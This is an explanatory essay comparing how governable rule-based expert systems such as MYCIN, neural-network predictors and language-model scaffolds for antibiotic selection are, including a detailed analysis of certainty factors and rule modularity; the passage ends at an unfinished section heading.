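# Are explicitly structured AI architectures easier to govern than end-to-end learned systems?

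## What the question asks

In an explicitly structured AI architecture, developers design the parts and the connections between them, and give each part a stated role. In an end-to-end learned system, developers train the whole system at once to turn inputs into outputs, without specifying the steps in between. Many systems fall between these two extremes. A common argument is that more structured systems are easier to govern because people can read their parts.

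### One task, three systems

Choosing an antibiotic for a hospital patient illustrates the difference well, because people have built very different kinds of software for it. The task is hard partly because treatment often has to start before laboratory tests show which drugs will work.

One way to build an AI system is to write rules for it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules written from specialists' knowledge to individual cases. A rule in such a program might read: if the patient's kidney function is below a certain level, then leave more time between doses of this drug. A pharmacist who thinks the rule is wrong can find it in the program and challenge it.

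Inda-Díaz, Johnning and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level*, took nearly the opposite approach and trained a neural network. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes them on. Nobody writes those numbers by hand. Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs come close to the right answers. The team used more than 12 million laboratory results on bacteria from blood infections in 30 European countries. For each bacterium, they hid some of the results and trained the network to predict them from the others, together with the patient's age, sex and country and the date. The network predicts which untested drugs would work, and a doctor still picks one. It contains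 no rule for these predictions that a microbiologist could look up and dispute.

The third way puts a program around a language model. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a lot of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. The program, called a scaffold, prompts the model, gives it tools and memory, and decides what happens next. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold built for pneumonia patients at two hospitals in Beijing. A language model first condensed the records of past patients into standard summaries. For a new patient, the program looks up the five most similar past patients and the drugs they received, retrieves relevant passages from clinical guidelines, adds rules that physicians wrote, and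 puts all of this into one prompt. The model replies with a drug and a dose. If the program can't parse the reply, it asks again, up to five times.

The physicians' rules are written like MYCIN's but work differently. An expert system applies its rules. In the pneumonia program, the physicians' rules are only text in a network's prompt, and no code blocks an answer that breaks them.

The three systems are also less purely structured or learned than they look. Inda-Díaz and colleagues gave each of 20 antibiotics its own small output network, a piece of designed structure inside a system that they trained as a whole. In *Personalized Antibiogram*, Goto, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2026) predicted resistance with decision trees, which are charts of yes-or-no questions. A person can follow a single tree, but the questions came from training, and each prediction adds up the outputs of many trees.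 The "reasoning systems" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes generate intermediate steps before a final answer. People can read those steps, but no designer fixed them, so they don't make the system explicitly structured in the sense meant here.

Scaffolds also vary in how the order of steps is set. People fixed the order in the pneumonia program, but in an agent the model's output helps determine the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent by its loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. They call the software that runs the loop a "harness" and use "scaffold" only for the added tools and memory. Many papers use the words interchangeably, and "scaffold" in the broad sense covers both.

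### Five tests of governability

Governability is how well people can inspect a system, predict its behavior, trace its failures, correct it and hold someone answerable for it. A system can quite easily meet some of these criteria and not others, so they can't be treated as a single property like "transparency".

A system is open to inspection if the people who must judge it can read its parts and see what each is for. The pneumonia scaffold is easy to inspect because a physician can open the prompt and read the rules, the similar cases and the guideline passages. But a physician could not have predicted its worst mistakes by reading them. Respiratory physicians reviewed 45 of its errors and judged 43 safe but suboptimal and two potentially unsafe. Both potentially unsafe recommendations took too little account of liver or kidney function, even though the written rules covered that subject.

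The trained network has the reverse profile. Prediction asks whether people can tell in advance what a system will do, or at least how often it will go wrong, and here Inda-Díaz and colleagues can make a fairly strong claim. For each drug, the network produces one score for "susceptible" and one for "resistant". The program compares the new score $s$ for a label with the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of past bacteria that truly had that label, and computes

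$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \le s\} + 1}{n + 1}.$$

It keeps the label only if $p$ exceeds a preset error rate $\varepsilon$. Sometimes both labels survive, which amounts to "don't know", and sometimes neither does. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the true label should drop out for about one bacterium in ten. On test data it dropped out for 9.9–10.1% of susceptible bacteria and 9.3–9.7% of resistant ones, depending on the species. So a hospital could know the error rate of a system whose inner workings nobody can read. (The team drew the test cases at random from the same 2007–2020 pool as the training cases. Whether the rates would hold in a later year, or in a country outside the pool, is a separate matter.)

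Failure attribution means finding the component and the step that caused a system to fail. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026), the computer scientist Jade Alglave asks whether an imagined personal agent that buys a plane ticket will drain the buyer's savings. If it does, and the scaffold kept a trace (the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in that run), the trace may show exactly which output of the model led to the purchase. Identifying that output does not correct the failure. The money may still be gone, and the model has no line that an engineer could edit to fix the problem.

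Correction covers both undoing a bad decision and changing the system so that the mistake doesn't recur. Banks are often good at undoing bad decisions. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of fraud that a bank misses in real time but catches soon enough to reverse the transaction. The customer gets the money back even if nobody finds out why the detector missed the fraud, so correcting the outcome doesn't require attributing the failure.

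The remaining test is accountability, which requires some person or body to answer for what the system does. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. In another of Alglave's examples, a passport renewal, the passport office owns the process and the route for intervening in it. The office could answer for a wrongly rejected application even if an unreadable network had rejected the photograph, so the system would pass the accountability test but fail the inspection test. Naming a responsible person is not enough, however. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, in systems that were not designed to take their judgement into account.

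### What readable structure can and cannot reveal

A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot tell why it did what it did. *How the machine thinks* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, examines systems such as spam filters and credit scoring and separates three sources of opacity. Companies and states may keep a system secret, the people looking at it may lack the technical skill to follow it, or the opacity may arise from how machine-learning methods work and the scale at which they run.

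Readable structure doesn't prevent secrecy. A vendor can withhold a list of if-then rules as easily as a file of network weights. Publication doesn't remove the other two obstacles to understanding. Inda-Díaz and colleagues put their model online for anyone to download, but that doesn't make it easier to follow. Where the obstacle is a lack of technical skill, structure helps some readers. A physician can follow a rule about kidney function written in clinical language, but probably not the code that retrieves similar cases.

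The case for structured systems is mostly about the remaining source of opacity, the method and its scale, and structure reduces that opacity only in the parts people designed. The language model inside the pneumonia scaffold is as opaque as it would be without the scaffold. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives a recent version of Burrell's point. Large models now have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers), and the paper treats their opacity as intrinsic to that complexity, with secrecy at most adding to it.

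Some tests can also be met when a system's inner workings are secret. Alglave points out that the chip designer Arm publishes a description of how its processors may behave without revealing how they work inside, so programmers can predict the behavior of a chip they aren't allowed to inspect. Alglave wonders whether something similar might be possible for language models, which would be a way to govern them without relying on readable parts.

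### Preventing failures and repairing them

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, a distinction that matters for architecture. People often blur it by using "oversight" for anything that keeps a system in check. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure, such as the programmed dose limits on a hospital infusion pump. Oversight, in their usage, works after the fact or at the level of management and policy. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. One example is the right to appeal an automated judgement to a human reviewer. Reid and colleagues draw a similar line between prevention controls and recovery controls.

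Prevention and repair require different things from a system. A preventive limit requires someone who can either specify beforehand what the system must not do or judge each case as it happens. A fuel-injection controller runs too fast for anyone to judge each case, so engineers have to get its limits right in advance. Repair requires someone to notice the failure and a way to reverse or soften it. A trace therefore helps with repair but doesn't prevent failures by itself. A hard limit in code may stop a bad action without revealing why the model produced it.

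Which side a measure falls on can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector, which one can describe as a machine plus an overseer or as a single system with a built-in check. The same ambiguity arises when a scaffold calls a second language model to check the first. A developer might present the checker as oversight, although it is also a learned component that somebody has to oversee.

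### The claim as premises

Several recent papers argue, with varying degrees of caution, that explicit structure can make AI systems easier to understand or trust. Alglave suggests that agentic systems, "if architected well", may be more trustworthy than a bare language model because they expose interfaces, where people can record and read what one component passes to another. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that learned systems need to be combined with explicit models of reasoning and coordination, and expect the combination to be more transparent and accountable. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, propose templates that assign a role to each of several language models, and present them as a way to build interpretable agents.

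An argument that readable parts make a system easier to govern needs roughly five premises. Each premise has to hold better for the structured system than for a learned system that does the same job.

1. People can read the parts. For written rules this is close to true by definition. For a scaffold it holds of the code and the prompts and fails for the model they surround.

2. Reading the parts tells people what the whole does. Zhang and colleagues' own numbers give some reason for doubt. They scored their program from 0 to 1 on how well its choice of drugs matched the choice of two experienced physicians, and then removed components. Adding guideline passages to the physicians' rules moved the score from 0.723 to 0.716. Adding the same passages when similar cases were also in the prompt raised it from 0.784 to 0.811. With only 70 test patients this may well be noise, but it is the pattern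 one would see if the worth of a part depended on its neighbours. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) raises a related worry about inferring an agent's behaviour from the answers of the language model inside it, since the two differ in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper concedes that its evidence is preliminary.

3. People can trace a fault to one part and mend it there without upsetting the rest. Reid and colleagues note that when several agents interact, some bad outcomes have no single point of failure to find.

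4. Institutions use these abilities. A readable rule protects nobody if no one has the time to read it or the authority to change it. Manheim and Homewood add that firms have incentives to hide their failures, or at least not to look for them very hard.

5. The structure survives competition. If a less structured system works better or costs less, developers will tend to switch to it, and whatever governability the structure provided goes too. In the pneumonia study structure clearly paid: the language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.49 alone and 0.81 inside the full program. But that model dates from 2024, and a stronger one might need less help. Somebody also has to keep the rules and the guideline passages up to date, an expense that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their own program and count among the weaknesses of the old expert systems.

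## What could be read and changed in MYCIN's rules

Expert systems are the strongest case for the argument that readable parts make a system easier to govern, because people wrote everything in them. MYCIN had no learned component. It held about 450 rules and some 1,000 further facts in tables. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, that they meant each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could use, understand or modify independently of the others. Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, but outside specialists in a blinded evaluation rated its advice on a par with that of Stanford's own faculty, so its weaknesses are not those of a toy program.

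### From a goal back to a question

A typical rule has two conditions and a hedged conclusion: if the Gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups) is negative, and the organism is round, then there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. "Strongly suggestive" stands for the number 0.8. Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program showed physicians sentences like this instead of computer code. The developers composed the rules from about 60 standard pieces, each with an English template that the program filled in. Physicians therefore read a translation of the same rule the program applied, and nobody had to keep a separate description up to date.

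MYCIN used backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and looking for ways to reach it. To identify an organism, the program collected every rule whose conclusion concerned an organism's identity. Each condition in those rules then became a goal, with its own rules to try. Where there were no rules, as for the Gram stain, the program asked the physician. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions.

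The physician could type WHY in response to any of these questions. In a session that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, and WHY makes it print the rule it is evaluating. Three of the rule's four conditions are listed as already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. The fourth is that the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 again) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the next rule in the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism.

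HOW works in the other direction, letting the physician pick an established fact and see where it came from. The program cites Rule 027 for the organism's use of oxygen. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

Both commands used a record that the program kept as it ran, which listed every goal, the rules tried for that goal, and why any rule failed. The explanations therefore could not be wrong about which rules the program had used. This is close to the best possible way to inspect a single decision, and many later systems offer less.

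### Numbers attached to rules

Most of MYCIN's rules express tendencies rather than certainties, so the experts attached a certainty factor to them. This is a number from −1 to 1 for how much the conditions should change someone's belief in the conclusion. Positive numbers raise the belief and negative ones lower it. A factor of 0.8 means that belief should rise a good deal from wherever it stood before, not that the conclusion has a probability of 0.8.

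When two rules with positive factors $x$ and $y$ support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as $x + y - xy$. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates the formula with a Mr. Holmes, who is away from home. A neighbor who is fond of practical jokes phones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing, and a more reliable neighbor then reports the same. Suppose the first call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of 0.5 and the second with 0.9. Together they give

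$$0.5 + 0.9 - (0.5)(0.9) = 0.95.$$

The second call closes 90% of the gap between 0.5 and 1, which brings the total to 0.95, so the total can approach certainty but never pass it. The factors multiply along a chain of rules. If a ringing alarm supports a burglary with a factor of 0.99, the two calls together support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

Some of MYCIN's behavior came from this arithmetic and not from any rule. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the developers' book, describes an example. Until about 1977, the program totaled the evidence for a conclusion and the evidence against it separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total in favor to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN dropped the conclusion because this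 was just below its threshold of 0.2, even though every rule involved could have been sensible. According to the chapter, Bill van Melle, a member of the team, fixed the problem by dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives about 0.99 here. He changed only one formula, but the change could alter any consultation in which the evidence conflicted. Because the fault and the fix were both in the formula, a physician could not have found either by reading all 450 rules.

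### What the rules left out

The computer scientist William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and had trouble with one of its simplest rules: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but didn't understand why the rule was correct.

The reason is that tetracycline binds in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that none of this is in the rule. Typing WHY doesn't help, because the command only finds the rule in which a question appears and the goal that the rule serves. Buchanan and Shortliffe mention that the team stored an author, a date, a justification and literature citations with rules. These notes might help a reader, but the program could only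 print them.

The missing reason matters most when a doctor should break the rule. A doctor who knows that the rule is there to prevent stained teeth may decide to give a child tetracycline anyway if the infection could be fatal. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it could stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or could work it out only slowly and tentatively, so it would be unfair to blame the gap on carelessness. Experienced doctors don't need to go through the intermediate steps, because these are the same for every patient. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. The account of tetracycline soon gets into chemical bonding, which few readers want.

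Readers also had to interpret the order of conditions within a rule for themselves. One rule links alcoholism to two kinds of bacteria. Its conditions, in order, are that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The order makes no difference to the rule's logic, but in a program that chains backward, it determines which questions the program asks first. The conditions about meningitis take the diagnosis from the general to the specific, a strategy that a teacher would want to explain to students. The rule's authors assumed that children aren't alcoholics, so the age condition keeps the program from asking the physician whether a child is one. The notation doesn't distinguish conditions that carry medical evidence from those that guide the questioning.

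The order of MYCIN's rules had no medical significance. The program tried them by number, and the numbers reflected when somebody had entered them. A student who wondered why it asked about alcoholism before steroids would have found no medical reason.

Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. His project report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), states that people other than the original authors found the rules difficult to modify. This is a participant's testimony, not a measured result, but the details are persuasive. Reorganizing the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, required many hours with the people who had written them, just to work out what individual conditions were for. Some terms had also drifted in meaning. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of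 contamination in a sample, because rule authors used whichever existing term produced the right result.

One rule shows the difficulty an outsider faced. It is a table that divides the amount of protein in the patient's spinal fluid into five ranges and gives factors in each range for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular infection. An expert summarized it for Clancey by saying that a value below 40 suggests a viral infection and a value above 100 suggests one of the other three. This summary rested on a further principle, that low values suggest a short illness and high values a severe or long one. Someone revising the table without knowing the principle has about twenty numbers and no way to tell which belong together.

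Buchanan and Shortliffe are frank about the same weakness. MYCIN's rules do not separate

- chance associations (at one hospital, *E. coli* may have infected proportionally more left-handed patients than right-handed ones),
- statistical correlations (meningitis outbreaks go with crowded living conditions),
- habits drawn from experience (drugs by mouth are less reliable in children than injections),
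- causes (streptomycin can cause deafness), and
- definitions (all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods),

nor do they mark facts about anatomy or about the classification of diseases. All of them appear as "if this, then that". Yet the difference determines what a reader should do about a rule that looks wrong. A definition doesn't need checking against new patients, whereas a correlation from one hospital may well fail at the next.

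The numbers attached to MYCIN's rules, called certainty factors, had a similar problem. One rule gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* when a burn patient has an infection, partly because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Buchanan and Shortliffe came to think that certainty factors measured the importance of acting on a conclusion more than the strength of belief in it. A later editor who changed such a number to fit new statistics on how often the organism occurs might unknowingly remove a safety margin.

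When people asked why the team hadn't published the rules as a service to doctors, part of the answer was that the rules were "not readable as text". They were easier to understand when applied to a patient with a goal in view than when read on the page. This was a major concession, because the team had made readability one of its main aims for the system.

Clancey's study still supports the case for written rules. It was possible only because there were rules to study, and it led to improvements. Clancey wrote a program that put back part of the missing knowledge by restating MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, the program printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defenses.

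By 1993 Clancey was less sure that making knowledge more explicit is always an improvement. NEOMYCIN contained the advice to ask general questions before specific ones. A programmer could replace that advice with the exact circumstances in which it applies, such as when the doctor is in a hurry and the finding is rare. But someone would then have to supply those facts in every case, and the program would no longer follow the advice in circumstances that nobody had thought to list. Clancey had also come to think that whether a program is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the community that uses it, not on the program alone.

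### Two meanings of "modular"

Rules that are hard to understand might still be easy to repair if the correctness of each one didn't depend on the others. People often cited this independence as the great advantage of rules. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, first presented in 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) argue that people had been using the word "modularity" for two different properties.

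Syntactic modularity means that one can add or remove a rule without rewriting the others, and the program still runs. Semantic modularity means that a rule stays correct whatever other rules one adds or removes. MYCIN's format guaranteed syntactic modularity because no rule called another by name. An earlier account, which Heckerman and Horvitz quote, proposed to demonstrate modularity by removing rules from a program one at a time and watching it continue to behave more or less reasonably. This is good evidence that the program doesn't crash, but not that the remaining rules still mean what their authors intended.

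The assumption that rules are semantically modular may be popular because it is convenient. A companion paper, *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), lists four benefits: experts can supply rules one at a time, explanations are simpler, upkeep is easier, and a short formula is enough to combine the evidence.

To state the property exactly, let $H$ be a hypothesis, $E$ a new piece of evidence, and $e$ whatever one already knows. How much $E$ should change belief in $H$ may depend on $e$, so a full certainty factor has three arguments, $CF(H,E,e)$. A MYCIN rule carries only one number, fixed in advance. The program therefore assumed that, for any $e$,

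$$CF(H,E,e) = CF(H,E,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no other evidence. In other words, a rule has the same force whether it is the first to apply or the tenth.

Whether this holds depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

$$\lambda(H,E,e) = \frac{p(E \mid H, e)}{p(E \mid \text{not } H, e)}.$$

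MYCIN's designers set some reasonable requirements for combining evidence, such as that the order in which it arrives should not affect the result. Heckerman and Horvitz report that any number meeting those requirements must rise and fall with $\lambda$. One conversion that agrees with MYCIN's formula is $CF = (\lambda - 1)/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is at least 1, and $CF = \lambda - 1$ when it is smaller. This gives a factor of 0 to evidence that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true ($\lambda = 1$), and a factor of 1 to evidence that could occur only if the hypothesis were true (infinite $\lambda$).

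When several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, semantic modularity then holds exactly when

$$p(E \mid H, e) = p(E \mid H) \quad\text{and}\quad p(E \mid \text{not } H, e) = p(E \mid \text{not } H).$$

This is conditional independence. If we know that the hypothesis is true, the earlier evidence must not help us predict the new evidence, and the same must hold if we know that the hypothesis is false.

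The certainty factors that MYCIN's designers originally defined fail the test even when the evidence is independent in this sense. Each factor was the rise in probability as a share of the largest possible rise, $(p(H \mid E) - p(H))/(1 - p(H))$. Suppose a disease has a probability of 1%, and a symptom is 99 times as likely with the disease as without it. The symptom raises the probability to 50%, which gives a factor of about 0.5. A second, independent symptom of the same strength raises it from 50% to 99%, which gives a factor of 0.98. So an expert could not have given either symptom one correct factor without knowing which would come first. Using the likelihood ratio removes this inconsistency but still requires conditional independence.

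### Three urns

Conditional independence is hard to arrange, even for careful rule writers. Heckerman and Horvitz use an example with balls and urns to show how easily it fails.

The paper starts with a case where semantic modularity holds. Someone has one of two urns, the first containing one white ball and two black ones, the second two white and one black. The person draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back. A white ball has probability 1/3 from the first urn and 2/3 from the second, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and the factor for "this is the first urn" is −0.5. The factor is the same for every white ball drawn, whatever the earlier draws were, so a rule with that factor would be semantically modular.

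Now there are three urns, equally likely at the start. Urn 1 is half white balls and half black, urn 2 is all white, and urn 3 is all black. The person again puts each ball back. How strongly does a black ball support urn 1?

If it is the first draw, a black ball has probability 1/2 from urn 1. "Not urn 1" means urn 2 or urn 3 with equal chances, so the probability of black is

$$\frac{(0)(1/3) + (1)(1/3)}{2/3} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

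The two probabilities are equal, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the certainty factor is 0. This means the black ball does not change belief in urn 1.

If the first ball was white instead, urn 3 is ruled out, so "not urn 1" now means urn 2, which contains no black balls. The probability of drawing black is still 1/2 from urn 1, but it is 0 otherwise, so $\lambda$ is infinite, the certainty factor is 1, and the same black ball now proves that the urn is urn 1.

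Two rules in MYCIN's style can express this example. One gives a black ball on the first draw a factor of 0 for urn 1, and the other, by symmetry, gives a white ball a factor of 0. For a white ball and a black ball together, the combining formula gives $0 + 0 - (0)(0) = 0$, but the right answer is 1. Reading the rules separately would not reveal this error, because each is correct by itself.

The trouble comes from "not urn 1", which is a mixture of two possibilities. Each draw changes the mixture and therefore the meaning of the next draw. The same thing happens whenever there are more than two mutually exclusive possibilities, and MYCIN chose among some 120 organisms. Heckerman and Horvitz cite a proof that in all such cases conditional independence is incompatible with updating belief more than once.

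### The alarm and the earthquake

Causes that compete to explain the same effect create a similar difficulty. Heckerman returns to the example of Holmes, who remembers that an earthquake can set off the burglar alarm. Holmes then turns on the radio and hears that an earthquake has occurred.

After the radio report of an earthquake, a sensible person is surer that the alarm is ringing but less worried about burglars, since the earthquake accounts for the noise. Under the rules, however, the report makes a burglary look more likely. If the rule from radio report to earthquake has a factor of 0.9998 and the rule from earthquake to ringing alarm has a factor of 0.95, combining them with the two phone calls brings the factor for the alarm to above 0.99. The rule "if the alarm is ringing, there is a burglary" then applies as before, and support for a burglary rises from 0.94 to about 0.99.

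A new rule could patch this by counting an earthquake as evidence against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7, say, but it would give the wrong result if nobody had phoned. The earthquake would then have no bearing on whether there was a burglar in the house, yet the rule would still lower belief in a burglary. To get every case right, Holmes would need a separate rule for each combination of the two phone calls and the radio report. That makes eight rules for three yes-or-no observations, and each further observation doubles the number.

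Heckerman adds a case in which all the evidence comes from one source. Radio, television and a newspaper each report thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the three combine to 0.875. The result is the same even if all three newsrooms relied on the same telephone interview, because a rule cannot record what its evidence has in common with another rule's evidence.

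### What this meant for MYCIN's maintainers

MYCIN's developers knew about the problem before outsiders wrote about it. In 1976 Clancey circulated a memo, reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, with three rules for deciding whether to take an umbrella. The rules gave a certainty factor for rain of 0.1 for a forecast with a 20% chance, 0.1 for many clouds, and −0.9 for summer. For a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula then in use combined these into −0.71. Clancey thought the result should be about +0.5, because clouds and forecasts of rain are unusual in summer and so are stronger evidence then. He concluded that a rule can look like a discrete object without being modular, and that these rules needed to be rewritten as rules that combine the conditions.

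The emails about that memo focused on whether people outside the project could correct the system. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule about meningitis without hurting the performance of the existing ones. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, thought firm guidelines for choosing the numbers would make this easier. He was blunter about the older rules for blood infections, saying that a new rule from an outsider would probably cause the system to malfunction.

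The team coped by coordinating. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe rule writers who set a new rule's number by looking up rules with similar evidence or conclusions, and who put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule where they could. The team found it best to appoint a "czar" to keep the whole rule base coherent. These methods work, but they depend on people who know the other rules, a need that independent rules were supposed to remove.

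The false assumption may have done little harm to patients' treatment, at least on paper. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to coarser scales. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the drugs in only three. One drug often covers many organisms, so the treatment can stay the same when the list changes. Many conclusions in MYCIN also rested on a single rule, so there was nothing to combine.

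Clancey and Cooper's test is decent evidence that the exact certainty factors mattered little, although ten cases is a small sample. It doesn't really address Heckerman and Horvitz's argument about semantic modularity, which concerns the effects of adding or removing rules, because Clancey and Cooper left every rule in place. The test also measured only the choice of antibiotics, and a program that had to name the single best diagnosis would have less room for error.

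### Which rules do stand alone

The objection does not apply to rules that hold without exception. If two lines are parallel, they don't meet, and adding another true rule can't change that. Heckerman splits this independence into two principles. Detachment means that the conclusion follows no matter how one learned that the condition holds, and locality means that it follows no matter what else one knows. The earthquake example violates detachment because it matters whether belief in the alarm came from the neighbors or from the radio. The patch violates locality because an earthquake should count against a burglary only if there is evidence of a burglary to explain away.

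Some expert systems worked well using only rules treated as certain. SACON, a structural engineering adviser that reused MYCIN's machinery, performed well with every certainty factor set to 1. But a rule written as certain can still have exceptions. The tetracycline rule is unqualified, yet a good doctor may have to break it. MYCIN also included the assumption that nobody under 18 is an alcoholic as a plain condition, though Clancey notes that it should probably have carried a certainty factor. Rules like these stay in the program while others are added and removed, even though they were never certain to be true.

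Heckerman and Horvitz recommend representing uncertain knowledge with a different structure, the influence diagram. The belief network, a close relative, offers the same kind of modularity, and Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, came to support it. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, presents it as a way to overcome many of the limits of certainty factors. A belief network is a diagram with a node for each thing that might be true and an arrow wherever one thing directly influences another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In Holmes's case, burglary and earthquake both point to the alarm. The alarm's table has an entry for a burglary alone, an earthquake alone, both, and neither, so this one table contains the whole interaction that the rules could not handle.

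Suppose Holmes then remembers that it is April 1, and that the neighbor was the victim of a prank last year. The diagram needs a new node, "April Fools' Day", with an arrow to "phone call". An expert has to revise the table for the phone call because of the new arrow, but can leave the tables for burglary, earthquake, alarm and radio report unchanged. This is the weaker modularity that Heckerman and Horvitz have in mind, in which a change can affect other parts but the arrows show which ones.

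Each yes-or-no cause added to a node doubles the size of its table, although there are methods for estimating many of the entries. The expert also has to get the arrows right, because leaving one out means there is no direct influence between the two nodes. For example, if the neighbor might be the thief, there should be an arrow directly from burglary to the phone call.

MYCIN had no map of which rules a change would affect. Its developers wrote tools that searched the rules for gaps and conflicts, but Buchanan and Shortliffe found these insufficient and decided that the best test of a rule base was to run it on cases. Like an engineer retraining a neural network, a physician correcting MYCIN had to test the system again to learn whether the change helped. Unlike the engineer, the physician could see from MYCIN's record of a case which rules had contributed to the bad advice, and could change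 one of them without rewording the others.

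## Why auditable diagnostic programs were rarely used in clinics

A physician who doubted MYCIN's advice could trace it back to the rules behind it, but the developers never put the program into use on the wards. They stopped work on the medical rules in 1978, and in the following years the program was used as a demonstration. Readable rules do little for patients if nobody uses the program, so it matters whether readability affected MYCIN's adoption.

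### How good the advice was

Poor advice doesn't explain why clinics rarely used these programs. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, compared MYCIN with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know the program's meningitis rules picked the cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with at least one bacterial, one viral, one fungal and one tuberculous infection.

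The team summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summary. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any textbook they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription.

For each case, eight specialists from other institutions then wrote down what they would have prescribed and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge on each of the ten cases.

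| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
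| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The 52 is a count, equivalent to an acceptance rate of 65% for MYCIN. That was slightly better than the best human's rate, though it may sound low for a program with a reputation for expert performance. The judges often disagreed with one another. In one case, two of them rejected the tuberculosis drugs that MYCIN recommended and most of the other judges wanted to give.

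MYCIN outscored the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, which is too small a difference to show that it was better. A statistical test did show that the ten prescribers weren't all equally good, but that result applies to the whole group, which included a student. It is safe to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, three of whom had the credentials to serve as judges.

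The program also prescribed few drugs. In all three cases where its treatment lacked majority approval from the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted a second drug added or two other drugs instead. The county hospital's doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

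Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. The study also left out everything that happens before a program gives advice, because the researchers entered the case summaries into MYCIN themselves and no busy doctor had to answer its questions.

### An hour at the terminal

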